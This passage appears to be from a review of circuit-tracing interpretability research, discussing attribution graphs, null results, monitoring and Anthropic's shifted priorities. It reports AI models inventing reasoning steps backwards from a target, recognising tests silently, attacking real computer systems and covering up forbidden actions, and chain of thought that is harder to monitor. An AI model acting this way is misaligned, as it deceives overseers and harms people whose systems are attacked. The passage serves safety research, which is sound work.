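Defenders of circuit tracing reply that these comparisons start after the hardest step. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already suspect that harmful intent matters and have examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and that their graphs suggested mechanisms they would not have guessed. They admit this judgement is subjective because they did not record their expectations beforehand. One good example in their favour is the over-refusal of spelled-out words, which researchers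 discovered because of a graph. But a tool for generating hypotheses should also be compared with other ways of generating them, and in *AuditBench* an AI investigator did better with black-box tools.

### Long reasoning and agents

Each attribution graph explains one output token. This suits a question whose answer depends on a single word, such as "Austin" or the "I" that begins a refusal, but is much less suited to a reasoning model, whose chain of thought might contain 10,000 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a graph within one to two hours, when the method works at all. At one hour each, reading the graphs for all 10,000 tokens would take about five years of full-time work.

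Automatic grouping and labelling could cut that time, but a graph would still treat all the earlier text as given, including text that the model wrote itself. Suppose an agent misreads a file, writes a false summary of it and, thousands of tokens later, deletes the wrong folder because of the summary. A graph for the delete command could lead back to the summary but would stop there. To find the original mistake, researchers would have to realise that the summary was false and draw another graph for the relevant word in it. The command may also depend on which earlier passages the model attended to, which the standard graph doesn't explain.

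One-token graphs can still help if researchers know where to look. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer for a calculation and wrote out steps that led to it. The steps looked like a normal calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the target to invent one of the intermediate numbers. The graph explained one number in a short piece of reasoning, which is far from explaining an agent's decisions over several hours.

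### When an investigation finds nothing

These gaps matter most when researchers treat finding no problems as evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their methods would very probably miss important computation, so such a result should lead to only a "very modest update" against the model being dangerous.

An invented example shows how modest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and an investigation would find such a mechanism 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is

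(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%.

The investigation has lowered the estimated risk only from 10% to about 7%. If it could find 95% of such mechanisms, the same result would lower the estimate to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the detection rate for attribution graphs. The one-quarter estimate can't be used instead, because it measures how often researchers learned something satisfying, not how often they found a danger that was present.

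### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term way to describe a model, and that they expected to move to quite different methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the main aim of Anthropic's team had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models work, at several levels of detail.

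Written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's internal activity could catch some of what the text leaves out.

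Another reason is that developers now have real incidents to explain. Lindsey mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted, or which parts of the situation influenced its decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's future behaviour.

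Some newer tools produce explanations that are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two models were trained together to minimise the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false phrase could survive if it improved the reconstruction. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, and anyone using the tool would need to do the same.

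The new priorities make some of the older problems less important. A monitor that reliably catches bad behaviour can be useful even if nobody fully understands why it works. But in a root-cause investigation, a missing cause or a misleading label could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

### How to judge a claim

The number of prompts limits what an experiment can show. A single well-tested case can prove that a mechanism exists, but not that it is common. If an explanation is correct on n randomly chosen prompts in a row, a rough upper limit on its failure rate p comes from solving

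(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

An explanation that holds on all 20 tested prompts could still fail on about one prompt in seven, because the upper limit on its failure rate is about 14%. This limit doesn't apply if researchers chose the prompts because the method worked on them.

A matched control should differ only in the thing being tested. A jailbreak prompt and its harmless control should ask about the same subject, and a random set of features used for comparison should match the chosen set in size and layers. Birardi and Paulo's state swaps in Gemma-2-2B were much more convincing because they included such a random set. Without a good control, even a failure is hard to interpret, as with Wagle and colleagues' unsuccessful repairs.

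The prompts used to test an explanation should be different from those used to find it. For jailbreaks, the test should include new attack methods as well as new requests. Kirch and colleagues' probes, for example, did much worse on attack methods that were not in their training data. If researchers try many features, strengths or thresholds, they should choose among them before looking at the final test prompts.

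It helps to compare an interpretability result with what a much simpler method would have achieved. For example, Mehrbod and colleagues restored refusals by removing a circuit, but changing only the first token of the reply also restored some of them, which makes the result less impressive. The simple method would usually be a linear probe for a detector, and a good black-box search for a claim about finding new weaknesses.

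An intervention that tests an explanation should act on the original model, hold as little as possible fixed, and change the output as the explanation predicts. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' test of the new-sentence features in Claude 3.5 Haiku supported their graph only when they froze attention.
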